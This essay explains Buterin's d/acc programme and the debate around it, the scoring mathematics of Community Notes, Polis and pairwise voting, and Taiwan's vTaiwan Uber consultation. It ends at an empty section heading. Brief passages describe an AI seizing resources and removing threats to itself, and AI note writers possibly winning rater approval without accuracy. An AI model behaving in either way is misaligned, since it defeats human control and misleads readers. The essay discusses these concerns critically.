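# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc essay, its bridging tools and the example of Taiwan

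## What the 2023 essay argues

In "My techno-optimism", published on his website on 27 November 2023, Vitalik Buterin discusses which technologies people should accelerate and which they should treat with suspicion. He proposes a programme called d/acc, which would accelerate technologies that protect people from harm and favour those that spread power over those that concentrate it. He also praises Community Notes and Polis, two online tools designed to find agreement among people who usually disagree. The essay does not mention Taiwan's use of such tools, which Buterin discussed in a separate essay in August 2024.

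Buterin co-founded Ethereum when he was 19. Ethereum is a blockchain, a kind of ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no one company controls it, and Fortune (2023) ranked it as the second most valuable in the world. By 2023, many people outside cryptocurrency were reading his essays on technology and politics.

### The setting in late 2023

Fortune presented the roughly 10,000-word essay as a response to Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had written six weeks earlier that markets and technology form a "techno-capital machine" that drives endless growth, and that more technology can solve any material problem. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", the idea that humanity might die out or permanently ruin its future,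 as one name for a sixty-year campaign against technology.

Andreessen's "patron saints" include two pseudonymous advocates of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technological progress in general to go faster. One of them, who writes as Beff Jezos, posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which bases its case on physics. It argues that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, that civilizations do this through markets, and that regulators who try to steer from above will fail because the system is too complex for them. Buterin shares some of the movement's impatience, for instance with slow drug approval. He is warier of its enthusiasm for weapons, which seems to him to rest on the assumption that America will be on the right side of most future wars. The *Notes* disclaim any particular loyalty to biological life, while Buterin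 ends his essay by calling humans the brightest star in the known universe.

Ten days before the essay came out, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board (O'Brien, 2023). Employees threatened to leave en masse, and Altman was back within days. Buterin thought the structure was well meant, since a non-profit board was supposed to stop a profit-seeking company from doing something catastrophic. But he judged the result an "abject failure" because a few unaccountable people had acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves. The episode supports his complaint about secrecy better than the one about concentrated power, because the board's own staff defeated it in under a week. Still, Buterin came away with a general distrust of plans to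 save the world by giving a small group extreme power and hoping for the best.

### Why direction matters as well as speed

Buterin begins by arguing that technology has brought large benefits. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are much larger than any of them. Delaying technology therefore also harms people, such as those who went without malaria vaccines while regulators deliberated. He thinks slowing even one sector is risky because the sectors depend on each other.

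Technology has also done damage, and Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about who repaired it. London's air is far cleaner than it was during the Great Smog of 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering. Buterin writes that later technology often fixes what earlier technology broke, but only when people deliberately work towards it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, and decades of concern about the climate led engineers and funders to work on solar panels. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gives a similar account of solar power in *Differential Technology Development*. Early panels could not compete on price, but persistent support kept production growing, and each doubling of the total shipped cut the price by about a fifth. Markets drove much of this progress, but not its early stage.

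The ozone case fits less well with any kind of accelerationism, because the Montreal Protocol worked by phasing chemicals out. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023) lists those chemicals with asbestos and DDT, and remarks that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones.

Buterin's optimism about technology becomes conditional when he turns to AI. He thinks it is a mistake to class AI with technologies like the aeroplane or the printing press, because it is a new type of mind that could overtake humans and become the dominant species on the planet. That has few precedents, such as humans overtaking monkeys or many-celled life overtaking single cells. In the scenario he describes, a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself, and humans use those resources and could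 be a threat. Buterin grants that this is a speculative story with several steps, but he thinks it deserves some worry because it has survived more than ten years of scrutiny.

Buterin also fears that AI could strengthen dictators even if it never rebels against humans. Despots with large empires cannot watch everyone and must rely on local agents, who dilute their orders, hence the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." Modern transport made distance less of a protection in the twentieth century, but rulers still had limited attention. AI could remove that limit too by interpreting surveillance data. OpenAI was then serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin worries about a political elite of 500 having the same leverage over a country. Dictators also face the risk that soldiers might refuse orders, which an army of robots would remove.

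Nielsen says he had largely missed that point about armies. He is also puzzled that Apple, which knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans, does not behave like the Stasi, and he finds the usual explanations unsatisfying. Evidently, having the means of control does not determine how their owners will use them. This is a reason to doubt that AI must lead to tyranny, but a government that already wants tyranny is still a cause for concern.

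Buterin concludes that people have to choose the direction of technology deliberately, because the pursuit of profit will not lead them to the right one. Nielsen, who admires the essay, thinks it leaves the main problem unsolved. Safety is often a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they have paid for it, so companies supply too little of it. He notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin appeals to developers' values by asking them to be more selective about what they build, but he does not specify how to change the market so that protection is profitable.

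### Defence and freedom

The "d" in d/acc stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. Buterin asks readers to consider defense first. Some technologies make it easier to attack people, in the broad sense of doing things against their interests that they feel they must react to, while others make it easier to defend against attacks. He argues that when the balance favors defense, fewer people die and less time goes into conflict. Free and open government also does better in such a world, a point he thinks people underrate.

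Switzerland is Buterin's main example. Its cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major decisions, and the country has survived dangerous neighbours partly through good political strategy and partly because of its mountains. Similar terrain helped the peoples of Zomia, an upland region of Asia described by the scholar James C. Scott, keep their independence. The open Eurasian steppe had no such barriers, and Buterin calls it the exact opposite of a governance utopia. He explains in his follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), that where defence is hard, people fight until the strongest of them rules.

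Buterin's inference from terrain to technology is weaker than he suggests. A mountain range shelters everyone who lives behind it, and no owner can switch it off or charge for it. Castles are a closer match for defences that somebody has to build and pay for, and they kept feudal lords in power. Buterin later addressed this in *d/acc: one year later*, which calls for defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia and rejects the medieval kind. Sandberg cites the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States period, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. The peaceful order they hoped for was authoritarian. Defence that is easy to mount protects whoever has it, including tyrants. Much of the argument therefore depends on decentralization, the condition that people can protect themselves without relying on a large central body. Buterin also hand-picks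 his examples and doesn't count how many mountainous places were despotisms.

Buterin draws a better argument from a dispute over Gitcoin Grants, a fund for projects around Ethereum. The fund used quadratic funding, which divides a shared pool so that many small donors count for more than one large one. Some of the highest-earning recipients were Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked. Buterin proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's share, and many hated the idea. He concludes that decentralised groups find it very hard to respond to bad behaviour, and that mob justice is rightly the standard example. Defensive technology reduces their need to respond. If computers are hard to break into, there is less need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, there is less need to go after people who spread a disease. This argument does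 not depend on mountainous geography. One dispute about grants is weak evidence for a claim about human psychology, but the link between better protection and less coercion is plausible without it.

In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin explains why he combines decentralization, defence and acceleration by describing what happens when one is missing. Spreading power without favouring defence creates a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and never leaves. If a central authority runs the defence, that authority may itself be the danger. His example is Covid, where government-funded research may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus is airborne. Without acceleration, whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

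### Four areas of defence

Buterin sorts defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. For large-scale physical defence, he cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, because he expects broken supply chains would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion. The example is awkward because a single company runs Starlink, and an army can use it to attack as easily as a hospital can use it to manage records.

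Biological defence covers the physical world at microscopic scale. Buterin describes a system that would detect a new pandemic automatically and give people around the world vaccines within a month. Local laboratories could make the vaccines from open designs, and people could take them as a nasal spray, without a nurse. He hopes that these tools and cleaner indoor air would make mandates unnecessary.

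Buterin divides defence in the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls it cyber-defence when agreement is easy, as when someone breaks into another person's digital wallet. One of his favoured tools here is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The holder of a digital passport could use one to prove to a website that they are a unique citizen of some country without showing which citizen, and the site could keep out fake accounts without collecting names.

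Info-defense is Buterin's name for protection where people disagree about who the attacker is, as with misinformation. His example is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that displays users' corrections when people across the political spectrum approve of them. Scams fall between info-defense and defense against hackers, because whether an investment is a fraud is more a matter of judgement than whether a hacker is a thief, but less so than most political controversies. Unlike a lock, info-defense has to draw on the judgement of a large group, and Buterin calls it inherently more collective for that reason. That judgement can also be wrong, and Nielsen points out that what is considered misinformation today may later become conventional wisdom.

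### An older idea, and the trouble with "defensive"

The core idea of d/acc predates the name, as Buterin acknowledges. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. He reasoned that people can break bans, and that a single breach might be fatal if the banned technology is a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere. But people may still be able to influence the order in which inventions arrive. On this view, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons.

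The version Buterin cites is an Oxford paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, *Differential technology development* (2022), which they later published in a journal as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They recommend advancing safety technologies and substitutes as well as defensive technologies. Sandberg, a co-author, explains that a safety technology modifies the risky thing itself, such as by adding locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, while a substitute replaces it, as solar power replaces fossil fuel. Buterin uses "defense" more loosely, to include some technologies of both kinds.

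Buterin differs from Bostrom mainly on politics, because he wants protection that does not depend on the good side being in charge. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue as vigorously as possible, and he welcomed advances that help attack and defence equally so long as responsible countries made them.

Either version depends on telling protective technologies from dangerous ones, and Nielsen doubts that this is easy. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. Judging a technology by its effects is also unreliable, because a group can cause deaths by withholding a vaccine, yet nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. He thinks most technologies are in some sense dual use, meaning they serve both attack and defence. He finds it clearer, though still tricky, to ask whose interest a technology serves.

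Buterin anticipates the objection that the line between attack and defence is blurred. He classes nuclear weapons as favouring attack and nuclear power as favouring neither side. People argue about whether high taxes reduce or increase freedom, he writes, without abandoning freedom as a principle, and he sees blurred edges as a reason to understand a principle better.

This is a fair reply as long as the doubtful cases really are at the edge. An air filter, for example, is hard to turn against anyone. But Sandberg, who supports the general approach, finds that it works best for technologies with direct effects and is less likely to work for general-purpose ones, whose consequences are unpredictable. People have predicted such consequences badly before. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors in the 1960s let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that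 do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it for the stealth bomber. AI, the invention that worries Buterin most, is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. With AI, then, the doubtful cases are central, and the comparison with freedom gives a developer little help in deciding what to build.

### "Democracy acceleration"

Polis also fits the word "defense" poorly, but for a different reason, and Buterin admits that critics could justly accuse him of "shoehorning". Defense protects well-meaning people from badly intentioned ones, or from nature. Polis helps well-meaning people find agreement, with no attacker involved. It groups participants by their votes and shows which statements all the groups support. Buterin offers another label for such tools, "democracy acceleration". In *d/acc: one year later* he adds an axis to his chart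 that runs from "survive" to "thrive". He writes there that Community Notes and Polis rest on similar ideas, but that Community Notes is for highly adversarial environments and Polis for reasonably cooperative ones. Success with Polis is therefore weak evidence that a tool can withstand people who want to wreck it.

Buterin would try these methods on Ethereum itself. A fairly small group of developers decides most changes to its software in regular calls. He thinks this works for technical questions but is inadequate when a change affects money or fundamental values. During several bitter disputes in 2016 and 2017, a tool called Carbonvote let the community signal its opinion, but it weighted votes by holdings of Ethereum's currency, so a few wealthy people dominated the result. Buterin suggests also counting other signs of membership, such as attending events or working on the software.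 He thinks such tools could also make the institutions that develop AI more democratic, which would address his complaint about the OpenAI board more directly than anything in his four areas of defence.

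## How Community Notes, Polis and pairwise voting find agreement

Carbonvote showed how much support a change to Ethereum had, but not whether it came from one camp or from people who usually disagree. Buterin is interested in three mechanisms that make this distinction: Community Notes, Polis, and pairwise voting, his own proposal for deciding how much a vote should count. All three treat agreement between two people as more informative when the two rarely agree.

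### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors on X write notes on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Twitter's first version, Birdwatch, showed a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a test that a large one-sided crowd could pass. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it:

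predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here u stands for a user and n for a note. μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, i_u is how generously this user rates, and i_n is how helpful the note is after the other terms are accounted for. f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which Buterin calls polarity. The model predicts a higher rating when f_u and f_n have the same sign, because their product is then positive, and a lower rating when their signs differ.

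The system has no data on anyone's politics. It adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that the resulting polarity scale closely matches left and right. The fitting procedure also penalises large numbers, five times as heavily for μ, i_u and i_n as for the two polarities. The model therefore explains a rating by shared viewpoint where it can, and only the remaining approval can count towards i_n, the note's helpfulness. According to Buterin's August 2023 essay *What do I think about Community Notes?*, X shows a note if its i_n is at least 0.40.

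An invented example that ignores the penalties shows the effect. Suppose μ = 0.2, every user has i_u = 0, and users belong to two camps with polarities of +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp rates note A 1, and everyone in the second rates it 0. The first camp supplies 90% of the raters, so the raw average is 0.9. Fitting these ratings requires 1 = 0.2 + i_n + f_n for the first camp and 0 = 0.2 + i_n − f_n for the second. The solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5, so note A stays hidden. Note B averages 0.8 in both camps, which gives f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.6, so X shows it despite its lower raw average. Neither equation for note A includes the first camp's share of raters, so recruiting more raters from that camp would not help the note.

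Buterin found the same tendency in a simulation. Good notes scored 0.30 on average, while equally well-rated but more polarizing notes scored 0.22. Both averages are below 0.40, so the simulation supports a claim about how notes rank but offers little evidence about which ones X would publish.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the approach on Twitter users. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. In a larger survey the following April, the reduction for the new model's notes was 26%, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The gain in perceived helpfulness was about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans, which fits the method's aim of reaching people whom ordinary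 fact-checks do not.

### The rules in 2026

The 0.40 threshold still applies, but a note must now pass other tests too. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) explains that a note's polarity must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which would also exclude note A, and that helpful ratings must outnumber unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. X holds a successful note back briefly before showing it and fixes its status permanently two weeks after it was written. Since November 2025, a second model, the Gaussian scorer, has been able to publish some notes with few ratings.

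X also limits what a displayed note can say. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), a note that classifies a post as "not misleading" cannot gain helpful status. Contributors can therefore use displayed notes to warn readers about a false post, but not to vouch for a true one that people wrongly doubt, which is also part of what Buterin means by info-defense.

Laprevotte calculates that, as a side effect, the heavy penalty on i_n works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. Note B from the illustration would score 0.32 after ten ratings and would not reach 0.40 until its eighteenth rating. Whether a note reaches the threshold therefore depends on how many people have rated it as well as how much they agree.

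### Checking the algorithm and attacking it

X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, and this openness is much of what Buterin admires about the system. When a note disappeared from a Chinese official's tweet, he could investigate the removal using the public data instead of relying on the company's explanation, which few moderation systems allow an outsider to do.

He also thinks the algorithm is too complex. The formula above is only one step in it. In the 2022 version, the system ran a first round of scoring, then removed raters whose judgements had matched the outcome less than 66% of the time and note writers with poor records. It then scored everything again. Wojcik and colleagues report that these filters removed roughly half of the raters. Although anyone may inspect such a complex system, most people will have to rely on someone else to check it.

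Buterin's second complaint is that the solutions can be unstable. The computer searches for a good fit in small steps and can settle on different answers depending on where it starts. A note close to the threshold might then appear or vanish for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes (13,202) later disappeared, and that notes on politics and health were especially likely to. Many of those disappearances may have been justified, since later raters can spot mistakes that earlier ones missed. Laprevotte identifies a clearer defect in the mathematics. A mildly favourable rating can push a note below the threshold because it adds more to the number of ratings than to the total approval.

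Buterin also worries about coordinated voting, which people have since tried. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account that posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down. About a day later, the note had lost its status. The timing does not prove that the campaign caused the change, but the reporters found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and one other.

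Attackers can suppress a note much more easily than they can get one published, because they only have to disrupt agreement between camps rather than imitate it. In Laprevotte's tests of X's current rules, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts could get only 4.0% of their targets published.

### Whether too few notes appear

The most common complaint about Community Notes is that it does too little. Of the 857,256 notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670, or about 11%. Laprevotte puts the average delay between a post and its published note at 26 hours. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median wait of six to seven hours for a first note and another six to seven for a verdict on it. Only 10.1% of those notes ended up with a helpful rating.

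Disagreement between camps only partly explains why so few posts receive a helpful note. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that 6.9% of 2,250 posts flagged by contributors received one. Claims that were harder to check received helpful notes at a 23% lower rate, even after allowing for how much attention the post had attracted. The study attributes this to raters disengaging when checking takes effort. A bridging algorithm cannot fix this because it can only use the ratings it receives.

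Reposts fall by an estimated 46% after X attaches a note, according to research cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). That research compared each post with a weighted blend of similar posts that had no note. But Laprevotte cites evidence that roughly 80% of a post's engagement happens before a note becomes visible. Together, these figures very roughly imply that a typical note prevents about a tenth of a post's total reposts.

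Notes do not seem to reduce later misleading posts by the users they correct, either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) examined 57,935 posts, matching those that had displayed notes with similar posts whose notes never qualified for display. The two groups of users did not detectably differ in their later behaviour. Any benefit would then have to come from the notes' effect on readers.

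Buterin defends the caution, saying he would rather let ten misleading tweets go without a note than have one tweet carry an unfair note. The engineers made the same choice when they set the penalties, because they thought showing bad notes would damage the project's reputation. Accuracy seems to have benefited: Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on Covid vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. An unfair note could turn a whole camp against the system, while a missing note leaves readers as informed as they were. This reasoning is less persuasive when a false medical claim is spreading quickly, because leaving it without a note also harms people.

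Laprevotte's results help distinguish notes withheld out of useful caution from those withheld for other reasons. Among 529,847 unpublished notes that passed the main model's other tests, about a third had good enough average ratings and only needed more ratings. Of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% had received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

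Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once it matches or beats five earlier published notes on each of eight measures of evidence, including support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. The rule would have added 35,945 notes. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, and 85.8% of their ratings of the added notes were favourable, compared with 86.5% for notes that X published but the rule would not have, and 90.8% for all notes X published. Attackers with five accounts would have managed to promote a note 17.7% of the time under the rule, instead of 4.0%.

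Buterin's defence is therefore a good argument for requiring agreement across camps, but a weaker one for making a note wait until enough people happen to see it. Some of that waiting does protect against manipulation.

### Notes written by AI

X has tried to get more notes by letting AI programs write them. It admitted the first in September 2025. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that a year later the number of notes reaching helpful status each day had risen by 86%. Contributors' ratings still determine which notes appear.

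Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which made this comparison unfair. In the individual ratings, centrists rated the AI notes about ten percentage points higher than the human ones. The advantage was much smaller among right-leaning raters, and close to zero in one version of the analysis, so the centrists' higher ratings are not quite evidence of bridging.

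The Community Writer, a program that runs on Grok models from X's parent company, SpaceXAI, wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those that reached helpful status. Its notes took up only 22% of contributors' ratings. It needs fewer ratings because it predicts which notes raters will like, and it can delete a note that is doing poorly after as few as three ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human.

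One company's software now drafts most of the corrections that readers see, which complicates the case for Community Notes as a decentralised tool. Thousands of strangers still decide which corrections to approve, and the software is open source and has to follow the same rules as any other AI writer. But because the company trains it on what raters have approved before, it may also get good at winning approval in ways that have little to do with accuracy.

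### How Polis finds common ground

In Polis, an organiser poses a question for discussion, participants submit short statements, and other participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on them one at a time. Officials in Taiwan have used it when discussing rules for ride-hailing services.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who include the tool's developers, explain in *Polis* how the software turns votes into groups. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 for a pass. Where a participant has not seen a statement, it fills in the average vote. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. It then uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to compress the table into a flat map on which people who vote alike sit close together. Finally, a clustering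 method divides the map into two to five opinion groups, using the number that separates them best.

The software next estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with each statement. For group g and statement c, the estimate is

P(g, c) = (1 + number in g who agree with c) / (2 + number in g who voted on c)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone has voted and stop the first few votes from counting for too much. To get the group-informed consensus, which Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus", the software multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

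C(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × … × P(g_k, c)

Suppose one group has 900 members and another has 100. A statement that wins 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one has 83% support overall, but it scores only about 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 60% support in both groups ranks higher, with a score of 0.36. A group's size has almost no effect on its influence, which protects minorities from being outvoted. However, a small faction able to form its own cluster could therefore lower the score of any statement it disliked.

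Community Notes places everyone on a continuous scale, so, as Wojcik and colleagues point out, it doesn't have to divide them into groups. Polis uses a cruder method, but its participants can see on the map which groups exist and what divides them. The Polis formula is also short enough to work out by hand, so Buterin's complaint about complexity applies to it much less.

People still have to interpret the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used Polis to gather public views on how a language model should behave. The software found two opinion groups, and the researchers took the statements with the highest consensus scores as candidates for the model's principles. They then merged duplicates by hand, so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it. A high consensus score also doesn't mean that a statement is important, since everyone may agree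 with it because it is trivial.

### How pairwise voting discounts like-minded voters

Polis and Community Notes select statements, while pairwise voting would change how much each person's vote counts, including in binding decisions. Buterin explains it in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024), starting from a problem raised by the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. By their reckoning, 10,000 independent votes have only as much influence as 100 votes cast as a bloc, because independent votes partly cancel each other out and a bloc's votes all go the same way.

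The idea grew out of quadratic funding, the method behind Gitcoin Grants, which Buterin designed with Weyl and Zoe Hitzig. In theory, quadratic funding is ideal if donors act independently, but even two colluding donors can extract an unlimited amount from the shared pool. Buterin's fix, pairwise-bounded quadratic funding, limits how much each pair of donors can draw from the pool. The more causes both donors support, the less of that amount goes to each cause.

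Pairwise voting treats ballots in the same way. Each pair of voters shares one vote, which the system splits over the issues on which the two agree. In Buterin's example, Alice, Bob and Charlie vote yes on issue C, while David and Eve vote no. An ordinary count gives yes a 3–2 win. But David and Eve agree on nothing else, so their pair's whole vote goes to no, with a weight of 1. Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything, so their three pairs' votes are spread over many issues. Together they contribute 11/12 to yes, so no wins. That total would arise if there were four issues and two of the three agreed on all four, while the third differed from them on one: 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 11/12.

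Pairwise voting gives less influence to people who vote alike. Buterin presents this as a correction for crowds who follow the same media and believe the same things. But the mechanism does not account for why people agree. Fishermen in one village, who may vote alike because they share a livelihood, would lose influence just as an online mob would. Polis, by contrast, gives a close-knit minority a strong voice.

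Someone who controls many accounts can also cheat the system by having them vote at random on issues the owner doesn't care about. Suppose the owner of 100 accounts cares about only one issue out of ten. If the accounts all vote the same way on every issue, their 4,950 pairs give that issue a weight of 495. If they vote at random on the other nine, its weight rises to about 990. Buterin argues that accounts with the same owner would vote identically and so receive the lowest weight, which is true if the owner cares about every issue.

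Buterin concedes that in the funding version of pairwise voting, the amount an attacker can take grows with the square of the number of accounts they control, when ideally it would grow only in proportion to that number. He describes finding a better mechanism as an open research problem. Until someone finds one, pairwise voting needs a separate way to verify that each account belongs to a different person, such as a zero-knowledge passport.

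## Taiwan and Plurality in Buterin's writing

Taiwan used Polis in a national consultation eight years before Buterin praised the tool in his 2023 essay. The essay does not name g0v, the volunteer community behind much of Taiwan's civic technology, or vTaiwan, the consultation process g0v built. Buterin addresses Glen Weyl's ideas in one sentence, telling Pluralists that d/acc can easily include their interest in better tools for democratic cooperation.

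Taiwan appears nine months later, in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, Buterin's review of the book *Plurality* by Weyl and Audrey Tang. He treats Tang's practical experience in Taiwan as one of the book's four main strands and gives three examples from there: g0v's rebuilt government websites, a Polis consultation on ride-hailing, and an app that warns people about scams. Buterin has ties to the book. He worked with Weyl on quadratic funding, contributed an example from physics to the book, and thanks Weyl and Tang for discussing the review with him.

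### Forking the government

Programmers "fork" a project when they copy its code and develop the copy separately, and "merge" when they bring the changes back into the original. g0v did this with public services. In *Plurality*'s chapter *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, Weyl and Tang explain that Kao Chia-liang and other civic hackers founded the group in 2012 because they were unhappy with the government's digital services and its lack of openness about data. They took data from official sites, whose addresses usually end in gov.tw, and presented it better at g0v.tw. Visitors who changed the "o" in an official address to a zero reached the volunteers' version, where they could discuss individual budget items. Some of these sites became more popular than the originals, and ministers began to adopt their designs.

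Buterin contrasts Plurality with the programme of Balaji Srinivasan, whose book *The Network State* proposes new communities with their own institutions. Srinivasan wants dissatisfied people to be able to leave and build something separate. Tang's volunteers also build separately, but everyone else soon benefits from their work. Buterin's example is lab-grown meat, which Florida had just banned. Srinivasan would ask how supporters of lab-grown meat could have their own city, while Weyl and Tang might ask how one society could let people eat either kind of meat and still cooperate on everything else.

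Forking suits websites because volunteers can publish a working alternative without permission and let users compare it with the original. People can't try out an alternative traffic law that way, so g0v needed the government's cooperation from the start when it turned to legislation.

### The Uber consultation

That cooperation followed the Sunflower Movement of 2014, in which protesters occupied parliament for about three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. g0v members helped broadcast and document the occupation. Participedia, a catalogue of public participation projects, reports that at a g0v hackathon that December, the minister Jaclyn Tsai asked for volunteers to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that they built vTaiwan and modelled it on Cornell University's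 RegulationRoom.

Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013 and came into conflict with the taxi trade. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, describes how vTaiwan took up the dispute in 2015. Facilitators from g0v first defined the topic and recruited Uber drivers, taxi companies, policymakers and others. More than 4,500 people then voted on 145 statements in Polis. The poll, *UberX 自用車載客*, was about whether UberX should follow the same laws as taxis and car-rental firms. The organisers asked participants to begin each statement with "I feel" and not to ask questions or reply to one another. They explained that they wanted to find the range of opinion and common ground, not to count how many people supported each side.

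Participants soon formed two groups, and opponents of Uber outnumbered supporters by about two to one, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018). Each side then tried to win wider support by writing about matters such as rider safety and liability insurance. Seven statements received almost universal approval, including calls for a fair regulatory regime, registration of private passenger vehicles, and letting drivers join several fleets and platforms.

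On 27 August 2015 the organisers held a public meeting and used the "I feel" statements as its agenda. In the transcript published by archive.tw (2015), the host welcomes people who had previously traded remarks online and were now in the same room. g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018) records that Uber accepted the outcome and that the government pledged to put every consensus item into a new regulation. Officials then turned the proposals into a draft bill, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that many of the proposals passed.

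Tang described one of the agreed rules in a July 2016 interview with archive.tw (2016). Private cars could legally carry passengers who booked through a digital platform, without being painted yellow, but only yellow taxis could pick people up on the street. This rule is a compromise, and much more specific than a call for fair regulation, which hardly anyone would oppose. Tang had also taken the Polis results into face-to-face talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, so the agreement was partly a result of those talks.

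The government went beyond the consensus. A new administration took office in 2016 and devised three tactics for moving UberX drivers to legal local services. The first was to cancel Uber's foreign investment (Collins and Tang, 2016). Tang doubted that any of the three would work alone, since the app could keep running without a local company. The first tactic resembles a demand that one opinion group made in the poll. According to an article by Tang, excerpted in Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, the group wanted Taipei to cancel the registration of Uber's Taiwanese company.

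Buterin says only that Taiwan used Polis in "agreeing on the rules" for ride-sharing services. This is accurate, but the agreement did not settle every issue. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2019) interviewed ride-sharing drivers who had worked through three phases of regulation. The drivers felt that regulation had made their work legitimate, but it had also restricted their access to the platforms and changed the job.

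### Twenty-six cases, or twenty-eight, or thirty

The usual evidence for vTaiwan's wider success comes from its own contributors. On a 2018 page, they counted 26 cases by the end of February that year and reported that 80% had led to "some decisive government action". They described three of the cases. For one, on intimate images shared without consent, they mentioned a survey but no government action.

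Later accounts made the claim stronger. *Plurality*, which Tang co-wrote, reports 28 issues, 80% of which led to "legislative action". The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* credits participants with helping to craft 26 pieces of national legislation. Participedia counts thirty issues. The change in wording matters more than the different totals, because a government can act on a proposal without making it law.

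One example is online alcohol sales, which Taiwan's finance ministry had wanted to legalise since about 2011. Merchants, e-commerce platforms and groups worried about children could not agree on the rules. In March 2016 about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they recommended that only a few platforms sell alcohol, and that buyers pay by credit card and collect their purchases at convenience stores. The government sent parliament a draft bill in late April. After President Tsai Ing-wen took office, her administration withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law.

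The number of participants is just as uncertain. MIT Technology Review reported that 200,000 people had taken part in a vTaiwan discussion, and *Plurality* gives about the same number of users. But People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* gives 200,000 as the size of the mailing list in 2020. Joining a mailing list takes far less effort than deliberating about a law, and even the Uber consultation drew only a few thousand voters.

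### "A tiger without teeth"

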